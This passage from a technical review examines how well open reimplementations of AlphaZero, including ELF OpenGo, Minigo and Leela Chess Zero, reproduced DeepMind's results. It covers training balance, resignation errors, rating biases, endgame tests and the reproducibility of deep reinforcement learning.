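Tian and colleagues measure the balance by the number of self-play games per training step. They give about 7 for AlphaGo Zero, 30 for AlphaZero and 13 for ELF OpenGo, and report that training suffered when ELF's ratio fell well below 10, probably because of severe overfitting. They therefore trained on a single machine with eight GPUs, since self-play couldn't have generated positions fast enough for more.

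The ratio leaves out batch size and game length, which both matter. The table below assumes 200 positions per game of Go, and 135 per game of chess, as in Leela's games in May 2018.

| Run | Games per step | Positions per step | Uses per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, three-day run | 7 | 2,048 | 1.5 |
| AlphaZero, Go | 30 | 4,096 | 0.7 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 63 | 4,096 | 0.5 |
| ELF OpenGo | 13 | 2,048 | 0.8 |
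| ELF OpenGo at 10 to 1 | 10 | 2,048 | 1.0 |
| Leela, May 2018 | 0.5 | 1,024 | 14 |

ELF's limit of 10 to 1 is about one use per position, which Leela's developers also considered ideal. But the limit can't be sharp, because AlphaGo Zero learned well at about 1.5 uses per position. AlphaGo Zero's 55% test may have helped, since a badly overfitted network would probably have failed it and generated no training games.

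AlphaZero's ratio of 30 self-play games per training step applies only to Go. Silver and colleagues list 44 million training games for chess, 24 million for shogi and 21 million for Go, each over 700,000 steps. A chess programmer who aimed for 30 to 1 would therefore generate only about half as many games per step as AlphaZero did. The ratios look like the result of running 5,000 TPUs at full speed on games of different lengths, and DeepMind probably didn't choose them.

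Minigo's developers at first planned for too many games per network, about 12,500, because the AlphaGo Zero paper describes the best player as generating 25,000 games in each iteration. They later noticed that about five million games divided among 700 saved networks is only 7,000 games per network. The 25,000 and 7,000 figures can both be right if only about 200 of the 700 networks passed the 55% test.

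Minigo's developers then reduced the number of games per network to 7,000 and doubled the training positions from one million to two million. At 200 positions per game, this raised the average number of times each position was used from 0.4 to 1.4. They made the change around network 165, and the program's results on a public Go server levelled off between networks 180 and 230. The developers didn't connect the two in the log. They were also changing other settings, and the results depended heavily on whether opponents knew how to exploit Minigo's weakness in ladders.

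Progress can slow even with a good ratio of self-play games to training steps. Minigo's ninth run produced 14 million games over 700,000 steps of 2,048 positions each, or 20 games per step, and its strength still tapered off. In the tenth run, the developers generated slightly more games per network and saw no real difference.

### Games played by several networks

Tian and colleagues ran many self-play workers on each GPU, which slowed each game. A game took about an hour, while training produced a new network every 10 to 15 minutes. By the time a game ended, the network it started with was four to six versions out of date.

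At first, the machines ran synchronously. When a new network was ready, every worker abandoned its current game and started a new one with that network. After the workers had produced enough games, the server trained for 1,000 steps and sent the result to separate machines for the 55% test. If the network failed, the workers played more games with the old one before training continued. This procedure threw away many unfinished games and left machines waiting for one another.

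The asynchronous version, which follows AlphaZero, has no test, and workers never abandon a game. They use the newest network for each move, so one network may play the opening and another the endgame. This version produced games more than five times as fast, and about 1.5 times as many games per training step. If ELF's ratio of 13 to 1 was measured after the change, the synchronized version had run at about 9 to 1, slightly below the limit.

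The drawback is that a game's result no longer reflects the play of a single network. The value target for an opening position partly depends on how well later networks played the rest of the game. Tian and colleagues found only a mild effect, though they give no figures. The replay buffer already contained games from more than 25 networks, so mixing networks within a game added little.

A small ELF network trained asynchronously for 12 hours beat one trained with the synchronized procedure for the same time by 100 games to 0. Tian's slides give the training time as a day. The asynchronous network had more games to learn from and was probably overfitting less. The score can't show that AlphaGo Zero was inefficient on DeepMind's own machines. DeepMind also ran self-play, training and evaluation in parallel, so ELF's synchronized version made machines wait more than the original did.

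The later framework *MiniZero* still uses synchronized training. Its server has all workers generate games with the latest network, one iteration at a time. Each game therefore comes from a single network, and the programmer can fix the balance between games and training in advance. On a small cluster with short games, the waiting probably wastes less computing time than it did on Facebook's 2,000 GPUs.

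### Training before there is enough data

At the start of a run the buffer is empty, so a training worker that begins immediately has only a few games to learn from. If the buffer held 500 games of 200 positions each, 1,000 training steps with 2,048 positions per step would use each position about 20 times. Tian and colleagues found that the network often overfitted to these early games before more arrived.

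They therefore require each of the buffer's 50 queues to hold at least 200 games before training starts, for a total of 10,000 games, or about two million positions. Training uses almost exactly that many positions in 1,000 steps, so the network sees each position about once before the program publishes a new version.

The first games are nearly random, so the program should also discard them fairly soon. Minigo's tenth run used a window that dropped them early, but according to *Results* this made little difference to how long the network took to get past the first stage of learning.

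Speeding up part of the system can cause a similar problem much later. Before Minigo's fourteenth run, the developers replaced their slow program for shuffling training positions. The time between networks fell from 30 to 20 minutes, and they had to add a rule making training wait for enough new games. The slow shuffling had apparently been giving self-play time to keep up.

### Resigning too early

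During training, DeepMind's programs resigned games that looked hopeless, and most reimplementations do the same. Resigning saves computation and keeps the buffer from filling with endgames that no longer matter. But when a player resigns, the program records a loss without checking whether the player would have lost.

Suppose the program resigns when the value falls to −0.9, which corresponds to a 5% chance of winning. If the network underestimates Black's chances, Black might have won 20% of the games it resigned. The program records all of them as wins for White, so the training data seem to confirm the low estimate. The next network then rates similar positions even lower, and the program resigns sooner.

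Early in ELF OpenGo's main run, the network overestimated White's chances, so Black resigned too soon and the replay buffer filled with short games that White had won. The value error fell during this time because predicting a White win was usually correct for those games. A developer watching only the error would have thought training was going well.

Tian and colleagues corrected the imbalance by drawing equal numbers of Black and White wins from the buffer. The value error then rose to a normal level and stayed there. In the slides, Tian also calls a large buffer the key, presumably because it dilutes a short period of one-sided games. Neither remedy corrects the false results. Equal sampling could also make the network's evaluation of the opening position slightly wrong if one colour really wins more often.

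To find out how often resignations are wrong, a program has to play some games to the end and check whether the player who would have resigned goes on to win. ELF automatically adjusts its resignation threshold to keep the rate of wrong resignations at 5%, following AlphaGo Zero. For Test20, Leela's developers planned to track the value at which resigning would be correct 95% of the time.

Minigo's developers had trouble deciding how many of these calibration games to play. They started the seventh run with 5%. When progress stalled, they suspected this was too few, so they went back to an earlier network and raised the share to 20%. In the tenth run they lowered it to 10%, the share DeepMind had used, and the program became clearly stronger, though they had also changed several other things.

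Calibration games can last two or three times as long as games that end in resignation, and most of the extra positions are already decided. If calibration games make up 10% of all games and the program samples all positions equally, they supply 18% to 25% of the training positions. Minigo avoided this by taking four positions from each game. Calibration games then had the same share of positions as of games, but each position in a short game got more weight than one in a long game. From the fourteenth run, Minigo enforced a split of 90% ordinary positions to 10% calibration positions.

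One of the developers also reversed the results of randomly chosen training examples to see how much damage wrong results do. Reversing 5% was enough to affect the value error dramatically. That 5% is close to the error rate allowed for resignations in AlphaGo Zero and ELF, although the comparison is rough because wrong resignations occur in particular kinds of positions, not at random.

An automatic resignation threshold reacts with a delay because, when all workers switch to a new network, the games that end in resignation finish first and the calibration games used to check the threshold finish last. Before Minigo's fourteenth run, a developer also had to read the error rate off a graph and edit a file by hand, which added hours. The developers set the threshold cautiously because it would stay in force for some time. An automatic system cut the delay to minutes in the fourteenth run,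 which got past random play much faster.

The right resignation threshold also depends on the search. When Minigo began to score untried moves as losses, its calibrated threshold, which had been between −0.8 and −0.95, rose to between −0.5 and −0.7. A program that uses another project's threshold may therefore resign far too early or far too late.

### Counting the games that finish first

The evaluation matches that decide whether a new network is good enough can have a similar bias. Requesting extra games makes up for those that never finish because a machine fails, but Tian and colleagues warn against requesting 1,000 games and calculating the win rate from the first 400 to finish, because those will mostly be short games.

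Suppose half of the games are short and half are long, and the new network wins 65% of the short games but only 35% of the long ones. Its true win rate is 50%. If the first 400 results all come from short games, its measured win rate is 65% and it passes the 55% test. It then generates the training data, although it is no better than the old network overall.

The remedy is to decide in advance which games count and wait for all of them to finish, replacing any lost when a machine fails. In ELF's synchronized version, the server handled such failures. AlphaZero doesn't require new networks to pass a test, but developers still need unbiased matches to see whether a run is making progress.

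### What Minigo's developers watched and learned

The workshop paper *Minigo* (2019) treats monitoring as a main part of reproducing AlphaZero, because the settings affect one another in complicated ways. After their third run failed, the developers returned to the 9×9 board to build better monitoring tools. The 9×9 run reached professional strength in about a week, and they then went back to the full-size board.

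According to *Results*, three measurements were the most useful. The first compared the value error on training games with the value error on games held back from training, which reveals overfitting. The second was the value error on a set of professional games, which stays the same as the program's style changes. The third was a rating from matches between Minigo's networks. The developers also recorded the average value during search and saved summaries of the search trees with the games.

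The measurements could also fail. During the seventh run, the program stopped saving held-back games for several networks, so the test set consisted of increasingly old games, which distorted the graphs. The developers could still track progress using the professional games.

In the fifth run, all three measurements improved after the learning rate fell, but later got worse. The developers suspected poor shuffling, the learning rate and too few new games per network. Once the run seemed beyond saving, they used the rest of it to try one setting after another, but doing this in an already damaged network didn't identify the cause. Later runs, most of which started from scratch, were more informative.

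| Run | Main change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | First full run on TPUs | Beat professionals, but not the best Leela Zero network |
| 10 | Fewer calibration games, a longer period at the middle learning rate, and other changes | Clearly stronger than run 9 |
| 11 | Untried moves start as draws | Unstable, stopped after three days |
| 12 | Batches of two simulations, down from eight | Slightly stronger, within normal variation |
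| 13 | Start from professional games | Strong start, but a lower peak than runs 10 and 12 |
| 14 | New data system, and later untried moves start as losses | Much stronger after the second change |
| 15 | Untried moves start as losses throughout | Slightly stronger than run 14 |

Run 10 differed from run 9 in five ways, so the developers could only guess which changes had helped. They thought the learning rate and the calibration games were the most useful. The strength of successive networks also varied a lot, so a small difference between the best networks of two runs meant little.

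In run 11, the developers misread a detail of the search, which destabilised the whole pipeline. They used DeepMind's starting value of 0 on a −1 to 1 scale, which made the player who was behind search too widely and the player who was ahead search too narrowly. Once one colour won more than half of its games, its policy targets became sharper and the other colour's became more diffuse. The resignation error rate fluctuated uncontrollably, and the delay in adjusting the resignation threshold made the fluctuations worse.

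The developers corrected the starting value around network 280 of run 14, after reading on a Leela Chess Zero forum what DeepMind had done. The gain was large, but the change came in the middle of a run. Run 15 used the new value from the start, and by its 330th network it had overtaken run 14's best, which makes the benefit of this correction the best-supported finding in the log.

The developers had not found this error by monitoring their own training. Runs 9, 10 and 12 all started untried moves at the value of the parent position, so matches between their networks couldn't reveal the error they shared. Minigo's repeated losses to Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo were the sign that something was missing. During run 15, the developers decided that their regular rating matches also needed outside opponents.

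## How close did the rebuilt systems come, and how was that measured?

Without AlphaZero's networks, developers can't test a rebuilt version against the original. They have instead used human professionals, an opponent that AlphaZero also played, other rebuilt programs, and positions with known correct moves.

Games against professionals can show that a program is superhuman, but not by how much if it wins every game. A shared opponent such as Stockfish allows an indirect comparison with AlphaZero if the conditions match. Games between rebuilt programs rank them against each other, but all of them could be weaker than AlphaZero. Tests on solved positions measure how far a program is from perfect play, and would also measure how far it is from AlphaZero if DeepMind had published AlphaZero's score on them.

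### ELF OpenGo's matches

ELF OpenGo's prototype won all 20 of its games against four Korean professionals in the spring of 2018. Kim Ji-seok and Shin Jin-seo ranked third and fifth in the world at the time, and Park Yeonghun and Choi Cheolhan ranked 23rd and 30th. Each played five games. According to Tian and colleagues, the program ran on a single V100 GPU and took 50 seconds per move, enough for about 80,000 simulations. It didn't search during its opponents' turns. The professionals had unlimited time and a bonus for winning, and the longest game took more than six hours.

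A program with an 86% chance of winning each game would win 20 in a row about 5% of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, the record therefore supports a win rate of at least 86%, or a lead of roughly 315 Elo points over these players. The true lead could be far larger, because straight wins alone can't set an upper limit on it.

In the slides on the project, Tian also reports 27 wins and no losses against Taiwanese professionals, with only 2,000 simulations per move. Tian doesn't give their names or ranks, so they may have been weaker than the Koreans. Still, the program won these games with a fortieth of the search it used against the Koreans, which suggests that its 20 wins against them took much less than its full strength.

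The program's play had weak spots. In some games against the Korean professionals, its estimated chance of winning dropped suddenly, for example after it misjudged a ladder. The professionals took the lead in those games but couldn't keep it.

The prototype also played Leela Zero, then the strongest open-source Go program, with 50 seconds per move for each side. It won 980 games and lost 18, a lead of about 700 Elo. Leela Zero's network was smaller, with 15 blocks of 192 channels compared with the prototype's 20 blocks of 224. It needed only a little over half as much computation per position, so Leela Zero should have been able to search more positions in the same time. The prototype's lead must therefore come mostly from a better network.

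*Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo* (Tian and Zitnick, 2018), published on 2 May 2018, first reported this comparison as a 200 to 0 win for ELF. After Leela Zero's developers alerted them to a problem, Tian and Zitnick found that their test setup had given Leela Zero less time than they intended. They reran the match, and ELF won 198 to 2. The shorter time had hardly changed the score, so readers could not have suspected the error from the original result.

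### From the prototype to the final network

The prototype's training mixed AlphaGo Zero's procedure with AlphaZero's, and nobody can repeat it because the code changed during training. Tian and colleagues then trained a new network from scratch with a fixed procedure. Tian's timeline labels this final network "Reproduce our own progress!"

The final network didn't play the professionals, so the claim that it is superhuman rests on its games against the prototype, which had beaten them 20 to 0. The final network matched the prototype after about a million training steps and won 60% of their games at the end of the run, after 1.5 million steps. Tian and colleagues hypothesize that a network clearly stronger than the prototype is probably superhuman too. This is reasonable, though two networks from the same team may share weaknesses that only a different opponent would exploit.

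After comparing networks, they selected the one from step 1.29 million as final and put it about 150 Elo above the prototype. A 150-point lead means winning about 70% of games, while the 60% win rate at the end of the run means a lead of only 70 points. So choosing a different network from the same run made a difference of about 80 points, as much as AlphaZero's published lead over AlphaGo Zero. Some of that difference may be luck, because the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be an overestimate.

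The claim that training reached superhuman strength in nine days also depends on judgement. If training ran at a steady pace, day nine of 16 fell at about step 840,000, before the network matched the prototype. The prototype's training also provided two weaker reference networks, one at the level of a strong amateur and one at the level of a typical professional. A network between the professional one and the prototype could well be superhuman, but no match against humans shows where in that range superhuman strength begins.

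"ELF OpenGo: An Analysis and Open Reimplementation of AlphaZero" also compared its network's predictions with human play. After about 125,000 training steps, the network predicted 46% of the moves in 1,000 professional games. This figure then stopped rising, although the network kept getting stronger. Agreement with professionals is therefore not a useful measure of strength beyond theirs.

These results don't allow a direct comparison between ELF OpenGo and DeepMind's programs. AlphaZero's published opponent in Go was AlphaGo Zero, and neither program is available to test against.

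### Minigo's draw with its rivals

*Minigo* reports that after ten days of training from scratch on 800 TPUs, Google's program could "play evenly" against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. This is good evidence that ELF's strength did not depend on something peculiar to Facebook's code, since another team built a similarly strong player with different software and hardware.

But Leela Zero and ELF are not independent points of reference. Leela Zero had by then trained on games from ELF's prototype, so draws with both are not fully separate evidence of Minigo's strength. Minigo's comparison with human players also runs through other programs, which makes it one step less direct than the comparison for ELF's final network. Each step adds sampling error, and a program's style can make it do unusually well or badly against a particular opponent.

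### Leela Chess Zero and the shared opponent

Chess allows a better comparison because anyone can run Stockfish 8, the version that AlphaZero beat, but the match is hard to recreate. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, AlphaZero ran on four TPUs in the preprint's match, and Stockfish ran on 64 threads with one gigabyte of memory for positions it had already searched. According to chess24, critics objected that Stockfish had too little memory and an unusual number of cores, and that a fixed minute per move stopped it from managing its own time. The journal paper reported new matches in response to these objections, so outsiders had several results to aim for.

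Leela seemed to be behind AlphaZero when the journal paper appeared. In the *Alphazero news* thread, the forum user Kai Laskos used the Leela Ratio, an index that compares the speed of Leela's hardware with Stockfish's and is set to 1 for AlphaZero's match. Leela needed a ratio of about 2.5 to get results like AlphaZero's, so Laskos judged that it still lagged "pretty significantly". Later that month, a volunteer estimated that one of Leela's newest networks was stronger than Stockfish 9 on four cores. The Leela Chess Zero project repeated the estimate in its progress report, but Stockfish had far more than four cores against AlphaZero.

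In January 2019, Leela's network 32585 played 100 games against Stockfish 8 in a match meant to imitate AlphaZero's. *Did 32585 outperform Alpha Zero at TCEC?*, a discussion Mike (2019) started afterwards, shows how hard it is to compare the two matches. Mike first compared Leela's score with 25 wins, 72 draws and 3 losses for AlphaZero, but he had misread the preprint's table, which lists 25 wins with White and 3 wins with Black. Another participant insisted that Leela was weaker because it had lost games and the preprint's AlphaZero had not. A third, Dietrich Kappe, replied that the proper comparison was the journal's 1,000-game match, which he believed had used set openings, as Leela's match did.

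Kappe seems to have picked the wrong match. In *Alphazero news*, Laskos says AlphaZero's long match was 1,000 games from one position, and cites a separate match in which DeepMind used the varied openings of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC). Laskos reports that AlphaZero won 17 games, drew 75 and lost 8 in that separate match.

| Match against Stockfish 8 | Openings | Wins, draws, losses | Score | Elo lead |
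|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, preprint | Starting position | 28, 72, 0 | 64% | 100 |
| AlphaZero, journal, main match | Starting position | 155, 839, 6 | 57.5% | 52 |
| AlphaZero, journal, varied openings | TCEC openings | 17, 75, 8 | 54.5% | 31 |
| Leela, network 32585 | Set openings | 24, 71, 5 | 59.5% | 67 |

The last two rows give the closest comparison, and Leela did better by five percentage points. The standard error of that difference is about 3.5 points, so two equally strong programs would often produce a gap of this size. Conditions also differed. Leela apparently ran at half strength in the first six games, while Stockfish had endgame tables and more memory than in AlphaZero's first match. A participant also noted that the games were much faster than AlphaZero's. The match suggests that Leela was roughly as strong as AlphaZero by then, but it can't establish which was stronger.

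### Did Leela pass AlphaZero in 2020?

Leela later played newer versions of Stockfish. Chess.com's *Leela Chess Zero* page reports that it lost the final of TCEC season 14 by 49.5 to 50.5. It won the season 15 final in May 2019 with 14 wins, 79 draws and 7 losses, and also won season 17 in 2020, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. *The TCEC18 Computer Chess Superfinal* reports that Stockfish won the season 18 final by 53.5 to 46.5, with 23 wins to Leela's 16.

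Forum users combined such results to compare Leela with AlphaZero. In *Alpha Zero vs. Leela Zero*, a thread begun by h1a8 (2019), one user argued that Leela must be stronger than AlphaZero because Leela was stronger than Stockfish 10, which was stronger than AlphaZero. Another pointed out that Leela's newest network had trained on more than 80 million games, compared with AlphaZero's 44 million, so even a win would not mean that Leela learned as efficiently.

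The argument depends heavily on which AlphaZero match it starts from. Laskos guessed that Stockfish 10 would lead Stockfish 8 by about 60 Elo, and Leela's score in the season 15 final corresponds to a lead of 24. If the Stockfish in that final was about as strong as version 10, then

Leela's lead over AlphaZero ≈ 60 + 24 − (AlphaZero's lead over Stockfish 8)

Using the preprint's lead of 100, Leela comes out 16 points behind AlphaZero. It comes out 32 points ahead using the main journal match and 53 points ahead using the varied openings. The season 15 result alone has a standard error of about 16 points, and the figure of 60 is only a guess.

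Adding ratings in this way may not be valid. Laskos argued that AlphaZero and Leela don't obey the Elo model when they play ordinary engines, so their results against one opponent are a poor guide to their results against another. Results also depend on the openings. Leela did much worse in games from the starting position against Stockfish 10 with an opening book than in games from the openings in DeepMind's paper.

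Haque and colleagues nevertheless state as fact in their conference paper that Leela surpassed AlphaZero's published strength in 2020. They rely on the project's own assessment, citing Leela Chess Zero's *What is Lc0?*, an introductory page for new users. The page's only sentence on the matter states that Leela's current networks have since surpassed AlphaZero. The version last updated in March 2021 gives no match, rating or hardware to support this, and doesn't mention 2020.

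Even so, by 2020 Leela on its tournament hardware was probably playing better than AlphaZero had in its published matches. AlphaZero led a 2016 version of Stockfish by at most 100 points, and by 2020 Leela and versions of Stockfish four years newer were each winning championships. Leela was therefore ahead of AlphaZero if Stockfish had improved by at least about 100 points in that time. This comparison covers playing strength, not the method. By 2021, according to Haque and colleagues, the strongest Leela networks, which the project used in tournaments, were trained on games that other Leela networks had played against themselves.

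### Why self-play ratings rise too fast

Elo ratings measure differences only between players in the same group. AlphaGo Zero's 5,185, Kim Ji-seok's 3,590 and Leela's 3,462 on a September 2020 computer chess list come from separate groups, so they can't be compared. Ratings also depend on thinking time. Silver and colleagues calculated the ratings in AlphaZero's training curves from games played at one second per move, much faster than its matches.

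Ratings from a program's own training run can also rise without the program improving, a problem Tian and colleagues examined with ELF OpenGo. These ratings are usually calculated by playing each network against the previous one and adding up the rating differences. If network B beats A in 60% of games, C beats B in 60%, and A beats C in 60%, then A is rated 0, B about 70 and C about 141, even though C usually loses to A. A run that kept cycling through networks like these three would gain about 70 points at each step without improving.

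Comparing networks more often can also raise the rating. Suppose every network wins 60% of its games against the one from 25,000 steps earlier, but only 65% against the one from 50,000 steps earlier. Over 1.5 million steps, the same networks would gain about 4,200 points when compared every 25,000 steps and about 3,200 when compared every 50,000. Tian and colleagues found that ratings in their run rose higher with the shorter interval.

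They compared both ratings with Nash averaging, which uses games between all pairs of networks. For each pair it takes the logarithm of the odds that network i beats network j,

a(i, j) = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is i's share of wins. It then finds the mix of networks that no single network can beat on average, called a Nash equilibrium, and rates each network by its average a(i, j) against that mix. In the example, the mix contains A, B and C in equal parts. Each one beats one of the others and loses to the third by the same margin, so all three get a rating of 0. A network that wins only 10% of its games against each of them gets −2.2.

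Playing every network against every other exposed a drop in ELF OpenGo's strength after step 300,000. But this method requires many more matchups, because thirty networks form 435 pairs, compared with 29 if each network plays only its predecessor.

### Swings in strength during training

ELF's strength against fixed opponents swung widely throughout its training run. Later networks were sometimes much weaker than earlier ones against all three reference networks, including the amateur-level one. Lowering the learning rate did not reduce the swings, although Tian and colleagues had expected it to. Tian calls the pattern "zig-zag" and lists why training works despite it among the open mysteries.

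A developer who tests only the last network of a run may therefore understate or overstate what the method can do. Two reproductions of the same system could differ by dozens of Elo points because one team stopped training at a high point and the other at a low one. Choosing the best network from a run helps produce a strong player, but a fair comparison of two methods would have to choose the network the same way for both.

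Which program plays which colour can affect a match result as much as the choice of network. When Tian and colleagues gave White twice as many simulations as Black, White won 80% to 90% of the games. When Black had twice as many, it won only 55% to 75%, and Black's benefit almost disappeared in the longest searches. They think the 7.5 points that White receives for moving second are worth a lot to a program this strong. In a match between such programs, each needs to play both colours equally often, or the result will partly reflect the scoring rules.

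### Ladders with known answers

Tian and colleagues tested ELF on 100 ladder positions with known answers, which can expose mistakes that an opponent could not exploit. They rotated and reflected each position to get eight versions, then counted how often networks from different stages of the training run played a move that showed they had misread the ladder.

Ladder play generally improved while the learning rate stayed the same, got worse after each cut in the rate, and then recovered. Searching with 6,400 simulations instead of 1,600 reduced ladder mistakes but didn't eliminate them. The final network could still be superhuman because, as Tian explains, it tends to choose moves that avoid ladders.

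Silver and colleagues had also found that AlphaGo Zero learned ladders surprisingly late, so ELF reproduced this feature of DeepMind's system as well as its general strength. DeepMind published no comparable ladder tests, so it is impossible to say whether AlphaGo Zero ended up better at ladders than ELF.

### Leela against endgame tablebases

Haque and colleagues tested far more positions against tablebases, covering every position in three kinds of three-piece endgame and six kinds of four-piece endgame, counting kings as pieces. A move counted as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. To bring Leela's search closer to AlphaZero's, the team switched off a feature that stops considering weak moves early. They also used a single thread to make the results repeatable.

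Researchers compared a weak network from early in a training run with the strongest network from the same run, which had a self-play rating 1,345 points higher. The four-piece endgames contain 20.6 million positions in total.

| Player | Mistakes with four pieces | Share of positions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak network, no search | 2,061,880 | 10% |
| Weak network, 400 simulations | 171,936 | 0.83% |
| Strong network, no search | 47,581 | 0.23% |
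| Strong network, 400 simulations | 714 | 0.0035% |

With three pieces on the board, the strong network made no mistakes when it used 400 simulations. With four, it made about one mistake per 29,000 positions, and more than half of those mistakes came in endings where each side had a king and a pawn. Search reduced the strong network's mistakes by a factor of 67, compared with 12 for the weak network. This fits AlphaZero's design, because better value estimates make the same number of simulations more useful.

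The remaining mistakes cluster in rare kinds of positions. In endings with a queen against a rook, only 3.4% of positions are draws, and in those the strong network chose a losing move 2% of the time without search. More simulations usually help, but not always immediately. In one position, the network's policy gave the winning move the highest probability, but a search of 1,600 simulations chose a drawing move because of an error in the value output. Leela needed about 2,700 simulations to settle on the winning move.

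Endgames with so few pieces are among the easiest positions in chess, so near-perfect results there are weak evidence of how often Leela errs in the middlegame. They do show that training and search were moving towards correct play, not just towards beating the previous network.

### Connect Four and Chomp

*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* covers whole games of Connect Four and Chomp, as well as sampled Connect Four positions. In Chomp, players take turns removing a square from a grid, together with everything below it and to its right. The player who has to take the top left square loses.

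The ordinary program and the version with extra training targets from the solver each played 60 games against itself across three random seeds, and the solver checked the moves.

| Game | Program | Moves matching the solver | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Ordinary | 78.5% | 0 of 60 |
| Connect Four | With solver targets | 84.9% | 0 of 60 |
| Chomp, 9×10 | Ordinary | 60.9% | 0 of 60 |
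| Chomp, 9×10 | With solver targets | 94.8% | 34 of 60 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | Ordinary | 47.4% | 0 of 60 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | With solver targets | 100% | 60 of 60 |

On both rectangular Chomp boards, the ordinary program gave up a winning position with its first move in every game, but it played perfectly in sample games on 9×9 and 10×10 boards. Square boards have a simple winning strategy. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the poisoned corner, which leaves one row and one column of equal length, and then copies every move the opponent makes. The program opened with this move. No such rule is known for rectangular boards, so its success on square ones may only mean that it had learned this strategy.

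The program with the perfect result on the 10×11 board found a winning move in only 29 of 35 randomly chosen positions. It had learned the positions that its own games reach and was less reliable in others.

The Connect Four test is stricter than the tablebase one. The solver's score depends on how quickly a player wins or loses, and only moves with the best score count as correct. A slower win, or a faster loss in a lost position, is therefore a mistake, though Haque and colleagues would have accepted both. Some errors were serious by any standard. In 14% of the positions that the solver scored as lost for the player to move, that player went on to win the game. The program then trains on those lost positions as if they were wins.

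These programs also had little training: the Connect Four programs played 14,000 games each, compared with AlphaZero's 44 million in chess. The results are good evidence that a program can improve steadily through self-play and still miss correct moves that a solver finds easily, but they can't show how well the programs would play after more training.

### The systems side by side

The table shows which standard of reproduction each system meets: the same method, the same playing strength, or the same scientific claim. It includes KataGo and AutoGo for comparison.

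| Date | System | Game | Hardware | Main evidence | Standard met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | ELF OpenGo, prototype | Go | One V100 in matches | 20–0 against professionals, 980–18 against Leela Zero | Same claim, for Go |
| 2018–2019 | ELF OpenGo, final network | Go | 2,000 GPUs for 16 days | About 150 Elo above the prototype | Same method; same claim for Go, indirectly |
| January 2019 | Leela Chess Zero, network 32585 | Chess | Volunteers' GPUs for self-play | 59.5% against Stockfish 8 | Similar method; roughly the same strength, in different conditions |
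| 2019 | Minigo | Go | 800 TPUs for 10 days | Even with Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo | Same method; same claim for Go, indirectly |
| June 2019 | KataGo, second run | Go | About 27 GPUs for 19 days | Slightly stronger than ELF OpenGo | Same claim for Go, by a different method |
| 2020 | Leela Chess Zero | Chess | Volunteers' GPUs for self-play | Won TCEC season 17 | Probably greater strength, by a changed method |
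| 2026 | Connect Four and Chomp programs | Connect Four, Chomp | Not stated | 47% to 79% of moves match a solver | Same method on a small scale |
| 2026 | AutoGo | Go | Four machines with workstation GPUs | "Plays OK", no rating | Similar method; strength not shown |

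## What do these attempts show about the reproducibility of deep reinforcement learning?

Deep reinforcement learning already had a reputation for being hard to reproduce when the first AlphaZero reimplementations appeared. Much of the evidence comes from simpler algorithms that control simulated robots or play Atari games without a tree search. Researchers can repeat those experiments many times, so they have taken measurements that nobody has taken for AlphaZero.

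### Seeds, codebases and small samples

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained one program ten times to make a simulated two-legged cheetah run. The runs differed only in their random seed, the number that starts a program's random number generator. When the runs were split into two groups of five, the groups' average scores differed by a statistically significant amount, so a careless researcher could have published one group as an improvement on the other. Different published codebases for the same algorithm also gave very different scores with the same settings.

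*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) examined why PPO, a popular learning algorithm, usually beats its predecessor, TRPO. Researchers had credited a new rule that limits how far each update can change the policy. But the standard PPO code also contained nine smaller details, such as rescaling the rewards and lowering the learning rate during training. On a simulated walking robot, PPO scored 3,292 and TRPO scored 2,791. PPO's score fell to 2,735 without the details, and TRPO's rose to 3,050 with them, so most of PPO's advantage came from the details rather than the new rule.

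Engstrom and colleagues could do this because the PPO code was public. Nobody outside DeepMind can take AlphaZero's program apart in the same way, so an unreported detail could be contributing to its strength without anyone knowing.

For *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues trained several published algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games. They then drew small samples from these runs to see what a typical paper, with only a few runs, might have reported. The results varied so much from sample to sample that an apparent advance could easily be due to luck.

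These studies mostly examine modest differences between algorithms, while DeepMind's main claim is about a much larger difference. A lucky random seed can't plausibly explain how a program that starts with random moves comes to beat professionals 20 to 0, though it could explain a good part of a margin like AlphaZero's lead of just under 80 Elo over AlphaGo Zero.

### What studies from 2026 add

Reporting has improved since then. According to the review *Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations* (2026), researchers now normally report 5 to 20 runs. The review still calls reproducibility a significant concern, because results depend so much on the network and the settings that a new method's contribution is hard to separate from the effect of tuning.

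In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained PPO and another algorithm, SAC, 100 times on each of 59 robot-control tasks. Only about 32% of the resulting sets of scores were compatible with a bell curve. When the task was to swing a pendulum upright, 30% of the PPO runs failed, but the usual summary, the mean plus or minus one standard deviation, didn't cover the failures. The uncertainty of the mean is even less informative, because it shrinks as researchers add runs, however widely the runs differ. Tanaka and Mahmood recommend reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

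If 30% of runs fail, a team that trains once has a 70% chance of seeing no failures, and a team that trains five times still has a 17% chance. Someone rebuilding the system from the paper can't tell from a single failed run whether the program has a bug or the seed was bad.

Fixing the seed doesn't solve this. In *GzDRL* (2026), the learning curves of a simulated flying robot coincided across five training runs with the same seed but varied widely across five runs with different seeds. Repeating a run exactly confirms that the program is deterministic, but the original seed may still have been lucky. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore asks that an experiment be traceable, that researchers measure the variance, and that the conclusions not depend on one hidden seed, rather than requiring identical output. ELF OpenGo's prototype isn't traceable because its code changed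 during training. Its final network is traceable, but Facebook trained it only once and so couldn't measure the variance between runs.

### What AlphaZero shares with other projects

*Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, a programmer's account from 2018, shows that silent errors take months to find even in a small project. The programmer was reproducing a paper by OpenAI and DeepMind on training agents from human feedback. The work took eight months instead of the planned three, although the computing cost only about $850. Getting the program to work in a supposedly simple test environment took four times as long as writing the first version.

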